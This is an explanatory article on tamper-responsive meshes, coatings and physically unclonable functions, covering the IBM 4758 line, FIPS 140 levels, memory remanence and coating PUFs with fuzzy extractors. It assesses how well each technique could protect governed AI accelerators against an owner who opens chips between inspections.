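# Tamper-responsive meshes, coatings and physically unclonable functions that record intrusion irreversibly

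## What it means for a device to record that it was opened

A tamper-responsive or tamper-evident enclosure is a physical barrier around electronics that permanently changes when someone breaks through it. Banks use these enclosures to protect the computers that process card PINs, and governments have long used them to protect cipher equipment. In some designs, breaking a mesh of fine conductive tracks makes the device erase its secret keys. In others, the intruder damages a coating or cover whose electrical properties nobody can reproduce, or triggers a mechanism that ruins the chip.

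AI governance researchers want to use the same techniques on AI accelerators, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could report how much computation a training run used, show which other chips they are connected to, prove where they are, or stop working without a current licence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a more general design in which a small auditable processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the whole system. Both proposals depend on physical protection, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem. They want it to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

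### Opening a chip and putting it back

Suppose an owner, the party that physically holds the devices, has 100,000 governed chips. A verifier, the party that wants to know whether anyone has opened them, sends an inspector once a year. The day after an inspection, the owner opens 1,000 of the chips, bypasses the monitoring hardware and uses them outside the rules for eleven months. Technicians then put everything back. At the next inspection, the inspector finds 100,000 chips in working order and can report only their condition that day. A more careful inspector would do no better, because no trace of the opening remains.

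If opening a chip always leaves a mark that the owner cannot remove and the inspector cannot miss, random inspections can detect large-scale tampering. When a fraction f of the chips carries the mark and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one marked chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 1 percent of the chips opened, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including one. This chance doesn't depend on when the owner opened the chips or how well the technicians closed them up. Petrie and Aarne aim for this level of verification, at which nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A few opened chips might escape detection, but they would be of little use for frontier training, for which O'Gara and colleagues gave more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators as an example.

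A device's owner is harder to defend against than a burglar. Anderson (2020), in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of *Security Engineering*, recalls that the difficult adversary for early bank security modules was the maintenance engineer, who could leave with the keys on a second visit. Banks mostly accepted this risk because they watched the computer room and controlled service visits. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) focuses more on opponents who hold many copies of a device without supervision, as buyers of pay-TV smartcards did. A data-centre owner is in the same position but has far more money, so it can afford to ruin some units while learning, and may write them off as ordinary hardware failures.

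Current commercial security features do not fill the gap. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used physical access to defeat the confidential-computing protections of Intel and AMD servers. These protections are meant to shield data even from the cloud provider, but chipmakers exclude physical access from their threat models.

### A sealed box with a key inside

Marketing departments like the phrase "tamper-proof", but according to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011), engineers treat it as an aspiration and speak instead of tamper resistance, detection, response and evidence. One example is enough to distinguish these four terms, a steel box containing a memory chip that stores a secret key.

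Tamper resistance is how hard it is to get into a device. Thicker steel and a continuous weld increase it, but an owner with a year and a good workshop can still cut the case open, copy the key and weld on a new lid.

Tamper evidence is a lasting sign of intrusion that a verifier can find later. Under Smith's definition, tampering must cause an "irreversible physical change to the device observable by subsequent audit". A seal across the lid is the familiar example, though Smith describes seals as often easy to defeat. In its slides, the engineering firm Grand Idea Studio adds tapes, glues and "bleeding" paint, and notes that such measures work only where somebody has a process for checking them.

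Tamper detection is a device's ability to sense a tampering attempt while it is happening. *Tamper Detection* (Caddy, 2011) describes suites of sensors, each specialised for one threat: physical penetration, extreme heat or cold, abnormal supply voltages, or X-rays. In the steel box, a lid switch or a light sensor would be enough. Detection alone leaves no record, so a sensor that trips as a saw cuts into the box, but is connected to nothing, doesn't help an inspector who arrives months later.

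Tamper response is the action that follows detection. The box might erase the key, shut down permanently or write an entry in a log. Deliberately erasing keys and other secrets is usually called zeroization. It is better than a log entry because an owner who is already inside the box may be able to delete the entry, but nobody can restore a key that no longer exists anywhere.

A response can double as evidence. The verifier need not study the weld; it is enough to ask the box for something that only the key makes possible. If the box cannot deliver, the key is gone, and either someone opened the box or something failed. (A flat battery has the same effect, which is a nuisance for everyone.)

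The tamper protection a governed chip needs depends on whether its owner is making claims about past use or promises about future use. For claims about past use, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient because it discourages a covert adversary, who breaks the rules only when nobody will find out. An overt adversary does not mind discovery, so a state that has decided to leave a treaty could open its chips openly and keep computing. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract the keys.

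### Keys, memory and attestation

A cryptographic key is a sequence of symbols that controls an operation such as encrypting or signing a message. Anyone with a copy can do everything the rightful holder can. An attacker without one must guess, and a random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values.

A device can store its key in volatile memory, such as static RAM, which holds its contents only while it has power, or in non-volatile memory, such as flash, which keeps them when the power is off. Volatile memory suits tamper response because it is easy to erase. In the first bank security modules, Anderson writes, designers ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid. However, volatile memory needs a battery that never runs out, and some memory chips keep traces of their contents after losing power. A key in non-volatile memory needs no battery, but it stays in the chip when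 the device is off and its sensors aren't working.

Attestation lets a verifier use the key from a distance. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) defines it as a process by which an outside party securely verifies a device's identity and other characteristics. In a typical scheme, the device holds a private signing key and the verifier holds the matching public key. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The device signs the number along with a statement of its identity, its firmware and perhaps the state of its tamper sensors, and the verifier checks the signature. The fresh number stops the owner from replaying an old statement.

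A valid signature proves that someone with the private key made it. To conclude that the chip is intact, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the enclosure. An owner who has extracted the key can use an ordinary computer to produce valid attestations for a chip that has been taken apart. Remote verification therefore depends on the physical barrier as much as in-person inspection does.

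### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) replaces the stored key with a property of the material. *PUFs at a Glance* (Rührmair and Holcomb, 2014) explains that manufacturing leaves small random variations in nearly all physical objects, and that nobody, including the original manufacturer, can fully control or deliberately reproduce them. A PUF is an object built so that an instrument or circuit can measure those variations by applying a stimulus (the challenge) and recording the result (the response).

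PUFs differ in how many challenges they accept. A "weak" PUF accepts one or very few and is used mainly as a source of keys. The most common example is static RAM, whose cells settle at 0 or 1 on power-up depending on tiny mismatches between their transistors. A "strong" PUF accepts so many challenges that an attacker who holds it cannot record all the responses. The earliest was a plastic token full of randomly placed glass spheres, which scatter a laser beam into a different pattern for each angle and point of entry. Its inventors estimated that it had about 10^10 independent challenge-response pairs.

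An enclosure can use its own barrier as the PUF. At enrolment, while the enclosure is known to be intact, someone takes a trusted set of measurements that serves as its fingerprint. Later measurements show whether the barrier still matches this fingerprint. The match is never exact, because temperature and noise shift the readings, so the device also stores helper data, which is non-secret information that corrects the errors and lets the device recover the same key each time. The key exists in digital form only briefly, when the device needs it, and no memory chip contains it while the power is off.

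The harder a fingerprint is to guess, the more useful it is. This difficulty is usually measured by min-entropy, which is −log2 of the probability of the most likely value. A perfectly random 128-bit key has a min-entropy of 128 bits. If the most likely value occurs a quarter of the time, the min-entropy is 2 bits, however long the key is.

Rührmair and Holcomb write that many PUFs "have been assumed to be tamper sensitive", meaning that an invasive attack would permanently and noticeably alter their responses. This assumption does not always hold. They cite work in which attackers read the responses of static-RAM PUFs by invasive means, and other work in which attackers altered a chip until it gave the same response as the target. The attackers did not have to copy the full random structure, because a clone of a weak PUF need only match a single response. Even if a coating or mesh is described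 as unclonable, drilling tests are therefore needed to establish whether it changes when someone drills through it.

### Three kinds of lasting loss

What an enclosure can lose for good is a secret, a fingerprint or a working circuit.

When a device erases a secret, the hardware may survive unharmed. An accelerator without its attestation key can still multiply matrices but cannot prove anything to the verifier, so the loss matters only if the verifier requires proof. Erasure is also not always permanent. Early bank modules routinely lost their keys when the maintenance crew opened the lid to change the batteries, and the bank's custodians loaded them again afterwards. This was convenient for a bank that trusted its own staff, but it would defeat the safeguard on a governed chip. The loss is permanent only if no second copy of the key exists and the owner cannot install a replacement that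 the verifier will accept.

Damage to the fingerprint records an intrusion without an alarm at the time, even when the device is unplugged. To hide the damage, the owner would have to restore a random structure so closely that any remaining difference is lost in the measurement noise. That noise also limits detection, because a tolerance wide enough to accept an intact enclosure in a hot server may also accept one with a very small hole. The verifier can measure the fingerprint during an inspection, or the device can measure it at start-up and derive its key from the measurements, in which case a changed fingerprint also means a lost key.

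Destroying the circuit is the most severe response to tampering, and the only one that by itself takes computing power away from an owner who does not care about being caught. Anderson describes military devices with memory chips in steel cans, alongside a thermite charge just large enough to destroy the chip without letting gas escape. The drawback is that a false alarm also destroys the device. A device that self-destructs in the cold cannot travel reliably by air freight, because aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Losing an AI accelerator this way would be more serious than losing a second-hand module, and a data centre has thousands of accelerators.

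### The FIPS 140 levels

Most buyers of tamper-responsive hardware describe it by its level under FIPS 140, a United States government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that hold keys and compute with them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current version, FIPS 140-3, as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels in each of eleven areas, only one of which is physical security. The requirements below follow summaries by the security laboratory atsec (2019) and by the chipmaker AMD in its primer *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

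| Level | Physical security |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence; an opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; detection and response at removable covers and doors; either built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or testing under such conditions |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage; protection against deliberately induced faults |

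A Level 3 steel box erases its key when someone lifts the lid, but someone who goes through the side wall meets strong material and not necessarily a sensor. At Level 4, going through any wall also erases the key. For an owner with time and tools, this is the difference that matters. Anderson calls the gap between the two levels huge, with Level 3 devices often easy for experts to attack. The gap arose when the standard adopted the first three of six levels proposed by IBM engineers and made the sixth its Level 4. IBM's 4758 security processor was the first commercial product to reach Level 4. Many of the better commercial systems from the 1990s to 2019 aimed between Levels 3 and 4, at what the trade calls "3.5" or "3+".

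FIPS 140-3 contains few requirements of its own and refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page, updated in November 2025, still named the 2012 edition, although ISO and IEC had replaced that edition in February. NIST scheduled FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, so a Level 4 claim on an older product may refer to a superseded version. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* list new guidance on environmental testing from 20 November 2026.

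It would be reasonable to ask for a Level 4 certificate for an enclosure around a governed chip, but the certificate addresses a somewhat different problem. NIST had in mind attackers such as hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure. It leaves the operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is good enough, but the operator of a governed chip is the party under inspection.

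## Battery-powered meshes that erase keys

The best-documented tamper-responsive enclosure belongs to the IBM 4758, a plug-in card for PCs and servers that went on sale in August 1997. The card is a small computer in a sealed package that encrypts and signs data and runs customers' programs. Most of its users were banks. Two of its designers, Smith and Weingart, explained in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1998) why they did not rely on tamper evidence alone. They feared someone could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool "even trained analysts". They also pointed out that the user might be the attacker, and that a manufacturer able to examine a suspect card might not want the liability for overlooking something. An inspector of governed chips would face the same difficulties.

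A battery-powered circuit monitors a mesh wrapped around the card's electronics. When the mesh changes, the circuit erases the memory that holds the keys.

### From the mesh to the erased key

Workers first enclose the circuit board in an inner cover, then fold thin flexible sheets containing the mesh around it like gift wrap. An ordinary connector would leave a hole in the wrapping, so the power and data lines exit through a flat cable between the folds. Workers then embed the package in potting, a compound that hardens into a solid block around it. A grounded metal shield on the outside reduces stray electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the processor is computing.

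The mesh's tracks are made of a non-metallic conductive material that closely resembles both the sheet and the potting, so an intruder has trouble finding a track and is very likely to damage one when removing the potting. The sensing circuit checks for broken tracks, contact between tracks or between layers, and changes in how well a track conducts.

This circuit has to work when the server is off, since an owner could otherwise unplug the card and open it without triggering a response. The same battery powers the circuit and the key memory. Unlike the makers of early bank modules, IBM put the batteries outside the mesh. Anderson points out that this left nothing inside to service, so a card can be permanently disabled once its mesh has been penetrated.

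The card keeps its keys in a small static RAM and stores larger amounts of data in flash memory, but only in encrypted form. Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001) that no tamper circuit can be guaranteed enough power to erase flash. Anyone willing to destroy a card can therefore read its flash, but will find only ciphertext if the key is gone. The second version of the card had 32 kilobytes of battery-backed memory, and erasing it was enough to make all the encrypted data unreadable.

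To erase the memory, the circuit connects the memory's power line directly to ground. At the same time, it electrically isolates the address, data and control lines, because current leaking in through them could preserve the contents. The hardware does this without the processor. Overwriting the keys in software would be slower and would require the processor to keep running properly during an attack. The circuit then disables the rest of the card by holding it in reset.

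### Why cutting the power may not be enough

A static RAM cell normally loses its bit when the power is cut because the remaining charge drains away, but this takes longer in the cold. According to *Tamper Resistance*, static RAM below about −20 °C can keep its contents for several seconds without power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen for minutes. Smith and Weingart warn that a cold memory can retain data even while its power line is shorted to ground, so an attempt to erase the keys on a frozen card could fail. The 4758 therefore has a temperature sensor that triggers the erasure before the memory gets that cold. Ionising radiation, such as X-rays, can also make static RAM retain its data, and a separate sensor detects the radiation.

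A memory cell that holds the same bit for years changes physically and begins to favour that value, an effect called imprinting. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was switched on, about 90 percent of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old keys, which was enough to recover them. The 4758's software counters imprinting by inverting the stored bits at intervals. In the later IBM 4765, the memory chip inverts the bits itself, and untrustworthy software elsewhere on the card cannot prevent it.

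Memory manufacturers do not design for remanence, the tendency of memory to keep traces of old data, and Anderson warns that it varies unpredictably within a single product line. A security module may pass a test with one maker's chips and fail with the same type of chip bought a year later. Governed accelerators would be in production for years, so their manufacturer would have to test every new batch of memory.

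The remaining sensors guard against abnormal voltages, irregular clock signals and overheating, which can make a processor skip a security check or make an error that helps an attacker work out the key. The 4758 generates its own clock signals inside the enclosure. It has two sets of limits for voltage and temperature, which Weingart's *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security* calls the operating range and the damage range. If conditions leave the operating range, the card stops until they return to normal. If they reach the damage range, it treats the event as tampering. The separate limits keep the card from treating a hot room or a poor power supply as an attack.

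IBM (2023) gives these limits for its current card, the 4770, in the card's security policy, a public document that accompanies a FIPS certificate.

| Condition | Card stops temporarily | Card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| Heat | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | | Below 2.4 V |

The lower erasure limit is well below −20 °C, the temperature at which static RAM begins to retain data for seconds after a power cut. This is probably because the newer cards do not rely on the memory fading. Their tamper controller overwrites the keys with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond.

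### The GORE envelope and two simpler barriers

IBM's mid-1980s prototype, µABYSS, had a loop of fine nichrome wire wound around the electronics and embedded in epoxy. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, showed the weakness of this approach by exposing a live, battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a device protected by wires in epoxy. IBM had moved to printed meshes long before then. *Tamper Proof, Tamper Evident Encryption Technology* (Isaacs, Morris and colleagues, 2013) describes one that IBM developed with the materials company W. L. Gore & Associates.

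*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a teardown of the GORE envelope from an IBM module. The envelope has four layers of tracks. On two of them, the tracks run diagonally and are about as wide as the gaps between them, which alone would leave part of the surface unprotected. The other two layers cover those gaps with zigzag tracks that are wider than the spaces between them. The tracks of one zigzag layer run exactly along the gaps of the other. On the most sensitive layer, the distance between tracks is at most 300 micrometres.

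Spacing matters because a hole can fall between two tracks, or cut into both without severing either. In a single layer where the tracks and gaps all have width w, a hole centred on a gap can span the gap and most of both neighbouring tracks, so a break is certain only when the hole is more than 3w wide. If a second layer covers the gaps, Immler and colleagues put the figure at 2w. For a payment-card industry test requirement that specifies tracks about 150 micrometres wide, they calculate a detectable hole size of 300 micrometres. A resistive mesh can also detect a partly cut track, because the lost width raises the track's resistance.

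The tracks are hard to see in an X-ray image, and their layout varies randomly from one device to the next. The random layout is probably the most useful feature against an owner with thousands of units, who could destroy a few to map the tracks, because the map of one unit does not fit another. The layers have little tensile strength, so when the researchers pulled them apart, the tracks tore and their resistance changed. An opaque resin that resists both tools and solvents surrounds the envelope, and other sensors, including one for light, are inside.

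HP's Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem, another bank security module, is much simpler. A cover presses against each side of the circuit board. Prying the covers apart relieves the pressure and opens several electrical contacts, which sets off the alarm. The covers also contain a mesh, but its tracks and gaps are 1 millimetre wide. By the rule for a single layer, it would be certain to detect only holes wider than about 3 millimetres. The mesh is one loop with a single input and output, so its layout could not be randomised in the same way. The module has two batteries on its carrier board and eight more on an expansion card.

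Even so, HP obtained FIPS 140-2 certificates for this module at Levels 3 and 4. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys when the temperature left a set range. A Level 4 certificate can therefore cover a fine four-layer envelope or a coarse single loop. Anyone writing requirements for governed chips would need to state the smallest hole the enclosure must detect, as well as the FIPS level.

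IBM also sold a cheaper card, the 4758 Model 23, whose main trigger is a contact under the cover instead of a mesh. IBM (2000) describes its protection circuitry as nearly identical to that of the Level 4 cards, but promises only that "many physical penetrations" will set it off. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* (2000) lists the Model 23 at Level 3 for physical security, with additional protection or testing for abnormal temperature and voltage. The erasure works as well as on the more expensive card, but an intruder who doesn't disturb the contact may never trigger it.

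### Arming at the factory

Erasing a key is useless if someone copied it earlier or had already modified the card when the key was created. IBM therefore has the card generate its key pair at the end of manufacturing, after sealing the card and activating the tamper circuit. The card uses its own random-number generator and keeps the private key in battery-backed memory, while IBM's certification authority at the factory signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to an untampered card with a particular version of the software. IBM keeps no database of the private keys, so it has no copy to restore after an erasure.

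From then on, the tamper circuit is never switched off. IBM describes its cards as tamper-protected "for life, from the moment" they leave the factory.

A verifier can check a card remotely using the kind of attestation described earlier. The card sends a signed report that includes details of its installed software, along with a chain of certificates linking its current key to IBM's factory. The chain can have several links because a card can replace its own key pair. It signs the new public key with the old private key, then deletes the old private key.

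IBM claims only that a valid signature means either that the named software on that untampered card signed the message, or that the software gave its key away. The verifier must also trust IBM, which could in principle certify a card with something extra inside. Smith and Weingart suggest that suspicious buyers open and examine a number of cards themselves. This destroys the cards, but it would be reasonable for a government relying on enclosures made in another country.

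A false alarm will eventually erase the keys of an unopened card. The 4758's designers were under commercial pressure to save such cards, so they devised a way for IBM to revive them. To use it safely, IBM would have to tell an unopened blank card from one that an attacker had modified and reassembled. Smith and Weingart call this "basically unsolvable", because an adversary who has taken a card apart can see everything in an intact blank card. Their compromise was to give revived cards a certificate that could indicate their history. The support team ultimately decided not to offer revival.

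According to IBM (2012), the next decade's card, the 4765, has no revival function, the factory can initialise each module only once, and every erasure triggered by tampering is final. A governed chip would also need erasure to be final. Otherwise, an owner could open a device, claim the alarm was false and ask the manufacturer to bring the device back into service.

A disabled card gives a remote verifier little information about what disabled it. The 4765 records the type of tamper event in registers that the host computer can read, and its designers included special firmware for examining failed cards. However, the card has lost the key it could have used to sign that record. Unless someone examines the hardware, the verifier has only the owner's word that the card got too cold during delivery and that nobody drilled into it.

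### What attackers have broken

The public evidence on the 4758 is unusually good because a capable group, Anderson and his students at Cambridge, tried to break the card from 2000 to 2005. They extracted keys from it, but Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that they "never figured out how to attack the hardware".

They succeeded through software. Most customers ran an IBM banking program called CCA on the card, and Anderson and Mike Bond found flaws in the commands that CCA accepted from the host computer. Someone with access to the host could use these flaws to make the card reveal PINs or keys. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) documents one such extraction, of a key for triple DES, a cipher that banks then used widely. The envelope stayed intact, so the tamper circuit was not triggered. The same project reported no known attack on the card's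 physical protection.

The leaked keys belonged to the banking program. The card's own identity key was in a lower layer of memory, which hardware locks close off before applications start, so the leak alone did not let anyone impersonate the card. But if the software that monitors a governed accelerator had a similar flaw, the owner could obtain that software's secrets while the device still correctly attested that nobody had opened it.

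According to Anderson, the known attacks on high-end systems have exploited logical flaws, not physical ones. Researchers found code in the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 module that allowed the export of live keys. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware and download all the module's secrets.

This record supports confidence that the mesh can resist a competent laboratory with a few cards, but it is weaker evidence about a state with thousands of cards and several years. The Cambridge group was skilled but small, and an intelligence agency that had found a way in would be unlikely to publish it. IBM designed the 4758 to stop what it called "funded organizations", but Anderson considers that classification dated, since ordinary attackers can now rent equipment that only such organisations used to own. Smith and Weingart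 reported in 1998 that IBM had been unable to defeat its own protection. They added that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that the race between defenders and attackers will continue.

### The line up to the 4770

IBM followed the 4758 with the 4764 in 2003 and later the 4765, both at Level 4. NIST's *Certificate #3164*, sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* (2021) and NIST's *Certificate #4558* record Level 4 for the next three models, the 4767, 4769 and 4770. The certificates for the 4769 and 4770 had the September 2026 sunset date common to all of FIPS 140-2, so their expiry does not indicate a weakness.

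The principle has hardly changed since 1997, though the electronics have become smaller and faster. The 4765 combines the tamper circuit and the most sensitive memory on one chip, and wipes that memory within microseconds of detecting an intrusion. Its other memory chips lose their data more slowly, but that data is encrypted and the key has already been erased. Temperature sensors on the chip and elsewhere in the module detect cooling even if it affects only one part of the card. If someone pulls the card out of its slot, it records a warning but keeps its keys, which the application can then erase.

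The 4770's 2023 policy still describes a tamper-detecting envelope, battery-backed memory and a card that becomes permanently inoperative after an intrusion. The general approach therefore cannot have been discontinued by 2019, when Immler and colleagues wrote that battery-monitored covers and envelopes of the GORE type had been widespread but were "now discontinued".

### The case against batteries

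A battery-powered enclosure needs uninterrupted power from manufacture to disposal. The 4765 warns its operator when the battery falls to 2.8 volts, and the 4770 erases its keys at 2.4 volts. The battery's life depends on how long the card spends unplugged, since the server supplies the power when it is on. Long storage drains it most, which is a problem for data centres that keep many spare cards.

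A bank with a dozen cards can easily change their batteries. But if 100,000 accelerators each needed a new battery every five years, technicians would have to change 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day. Smith and Weingart list "bungled battery removal" among the causes of accidental erasure, so mistakes could be expensive.

Shipping is harder still because the card is already armed when it leaves the factory. Immler and colleagues report that such devices are typically sent by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM's manual for the 4769 lists a shipping temperature range of −34 to +60 °C. A cold aircraft hold, at −40 °C, is below both that range and the 4770's erasure limit of −38 °C. Smith and Weingart knew that arming cards at the factory would complicate distribution, but they chose to do so because a card armed only on arrival could have been modified in transit.

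Once installed, the cards must be kept at moderate temperatures. The 4765 is specified to operate only at 10 to 35 °C, a range Immler and colleagues consider narrow compared with that of ordinary chips. IBM's manual gives the 4769 a range of 5 to 40 °C. These are temperatures around the card, and the inside gets hotter. Dyer and colleagues found that the sealed package made heat difficult to remove, which limited how fast the components inside could run. The 4769 draws at most about 23 watts.

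Vibration, power-supply disturbances and electromagnetic interference can also cause false alarms, although Anderson considers temperature the worst problem. Making the alarm more sensitive catches more intrusions but also causes more false alarms. Isaacs and colleagues call their package reliable in the field, but they worked for its suppliers, IBM and Gore. Even at a false-alarm rate of one per thousand devices a year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators would lose about 100 a year.

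Making the mesh requires specialised materials and equipment, so a buyer may depend on a single supplier. Immler and colleagues object that this leaves no free market and raises questions of trust, particularly as the makers publish few details. If the supplier stops production, a device maker may have to redesign its enclosure and have it certified again. In an agreement between rival states, each side would also have to be confident that the supplier had not given the other a way through the mesh.

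Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery supplies too little power for a measurement sensitive enough to detect careful tampering. For example, a one-ampere-hour battery that has to last five years (about 43,800 hours) without outside power can supply an average current of only about 23 microamperes, which at 3 volts is less than 70 microwatts. The key memory, the mesh and every other sensor have to share that power. Weingart likewise notes in slides on the 4758 that the designers had to do everything "on a battery budget".

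Sensitive measurements use more energy because small changes in a track are hard to separate from electrical noise. Averaging reduces random noise, but halving it takes four times as many readings. Precise amplifiers and converters also draw current whenever they are on. Measuring less often saves power but gives an intruder more time between readings. A designer can instead save power by checking continuously for only large changes, such as a broken track or a short circuit, but a small, careful alteration may then go undetected.

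Obermaier and Immler concede that a battery has the great advantage of letting the device respond the moment someone breaks in, but they would still put more effort into PUF-based enclosures, which need no battery. The Cambridge result weakens their case a little, since years of work on a battery-powered mesh produced no physical break. A designer could also use mains power for finer measurements whenever the server is on. But the owner decides when to unplug the device, so a careful intruder will face only the measurements the battery can support.

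## Chip coatings whose electrical properties form the key

A chip without a battery can still record an intrusion if it computes its key at start-up from a coating that an intruder has to cut through. Posch (1998) suggested this for smart cards in *Protecting Devices by Active Coating*. The coating would be an uneven mixture, for example of conductors and insulators, that nobody could reproduce, and the device would check its electrical signature whenever necessary. Other smart-card coatings were just hard to remove, sometimes with a sensor underneath to confirm that the coating was still there. Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006) point out in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* that such a sensor produces a single yes-or-no signal, which a well-equipped attacker can tamper with. In their own design, built at Philips Research, the chip instead needs the coating's electrical properties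 to compute its key, which it never keeps in permanent memory.

### An opaque layer over capacitance sensors

The Philips coating is about 6 micrometres thick, and a manufacturer can spray it onto a finished chip. It consists of aluminophosphate, a hard material that resists chemicals, mixed with particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide. The particles vary randomly in size, shape and position. They also absorb light from infrared to ultraviolet, so nobody can see the circuits through the coating.

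The chip's top metal layer contains an array of comb-shaped sensors. Each measures capacitance, the amount of electric charge that the two halves of the comb hold at a given voltage. The capacitance depends on the particles in the coating directly above the sensor, and is so sensitive to their positions that someone who measures the same coating from outside gets different values.

To take a reading, a circuit on the chip connects one sensor to an oscillator and counts the clock cycles during 1,024 oscillations. The sensor's capacitance affects the oscillator's frequency and therefore the count. Temperature and supply voltage affect the count too, so the circuit takes two more, one with no sensor connected (C₀) and one with a reference sensor (C_ref). It then computes (Cᵢ − C₀) / (C_ref − C₀) for each sensor i. Subtracting C₀ removes the circuit's own contribution, and dividing cancels any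 change that scales all the sensor values by the same factor.

### From a noisy reading to an exact key

Some noise remains even after this correction, but a cryptographic key works only if every bit is right. The fuzzy extractor, proposed by Dodis, Reyzin and Smith in *Fuzzy Extractors* (2004), solves this problem with two procedures. The first runs once, at enrolment, and produces a key and helper data. The second runs at every start-up and recovers the key from the helper data and a fresh reading, provided that reading is close enough to the original.

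Both procedures begin with quantization, which turns each reading into one of a few symbols. Suppose readings range from 0 to 4,000 units and the designer divides this range into eight 500-unit bins, numbered 0 to 7. At enrolment, one sensor reads 1,237, which falls in bin 2 (1,000 to 1,500). The centre of that bin is 1,250, so the chip stores an offset of +13. Months later the sensor reads 1,300. The chip adds 13 and gets 1,313, which is again in bin 2. If someone damages the coating and the reading jumps to 3,300, the sum is 3,313, which is in bin 6.

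The offset matters most for readings near the edge of a bin. Without it, a reading of 1,490 at enrolment would move into bin 3 after a rise of only 10 units. With an offset of −240, the adjusted reading starts at the centre of the bin, as every other sensor's does, and can drift by almost 250 units either way. An owner who reads the offset of +13 learns only that the original reading was 13 units below the centre of some bin, so it could have been 237, 737, 1,237 or any of five other values.

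An error-correcting code deals with the larger errors that remain. The chip first writes each bin number as three bits in a Gray code, in which neighbouring bins differ by one bit. Bin 2 is 011, bin 3 is 010 and bin 6 is 101. Suppose the secret is a single bit, 1. At enrolment the chip repeats it three times to get 111, then combines this with the sensor's 011 using exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever the two differ. It stores the result, 100, as more helper data. At start-up the chip applies exclusive-or to 100 and the new sensor bits, then takes the majority of the resulting bits as the secret.

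| Later reading | Bin after adding 13 | Sensor bits | Combined with 100 | Recovered secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 (ordinary noise) | 2 | 011 | 111 | 1 |
| 1,520 (unusual noise) | 3 | 010 | 110 | 1 |
| 3,300 (damage) | 6 | 101 | 001 | 0 |

The stored value 100 doesn't reveal the secret, since the sensor bits could have been 011 with a secret of 1 or 100 with a secret of 0. But three bits of fingerprint have produced only one bit of key. Practical codes lose fewer bits, but they also give up part of the fingerprint to tolerate errors. Fuzzy extractors usually finish with privacy amplification, which compresses the result so that any partial knowledge an attacker has gained becomes useless.

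All this assumes that each bin is equally likely. Real readings cluster around an average, so with bins of equal width an attacker could improve their chances by guessing a middle bin. Tuyls and colleagues made the middle bins narrower and the outer bins wider, so that each contains an eighth of the expected readings. They also rescaled the readings before computing the offsets, because in raw units a large offset could only come from a wide bin, which would help an attacker narrow down the possible bins.

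Maringer and Hiller (2025) point out in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* that when bins are equally likely, readings in the narrow middle bins are more prone to errors. In a wide outer bin, a sensor's reading can change considerably without changing its symbol, so the sensor may miss an intrusion. Bins of equal width handle noise evenly, but some symbols then occur more often than others.

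Enrolment also requires a trustworthy enroller. In the Philips scheme, the chip treats the new key as a private key and outputs the matching public key. The enroller signs this public key and the helper data separately. At every start-up, the chip checks the signature on the helper data, recovers a private key, computes the public key from it and checks that public key against the enroller's other signature. If either check fails, the chip shuts down permanently.

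The signature on the helper data is especially important for a governed chip. Without it, an owner who had opened the chip and learned the key could calculate new helper data that would let the damaged coating produce the old key. The chip would then start normally when inspected.

### How much randomness a coating holds

Skoric, Maubach and colleagues (2006), in *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs*, modelled each sensor as two parallel plates with particles between them. They found that the entropy of the capacitance (its randomness in bits) grows in proportion to √n (log n)^(3/2), where n is the number of particles that would fit in a row from one plate to the other. For a fixed distance between the plates, finer particles give a larger n. Raising n from 10 to 100 increases the entropy about ninefold.

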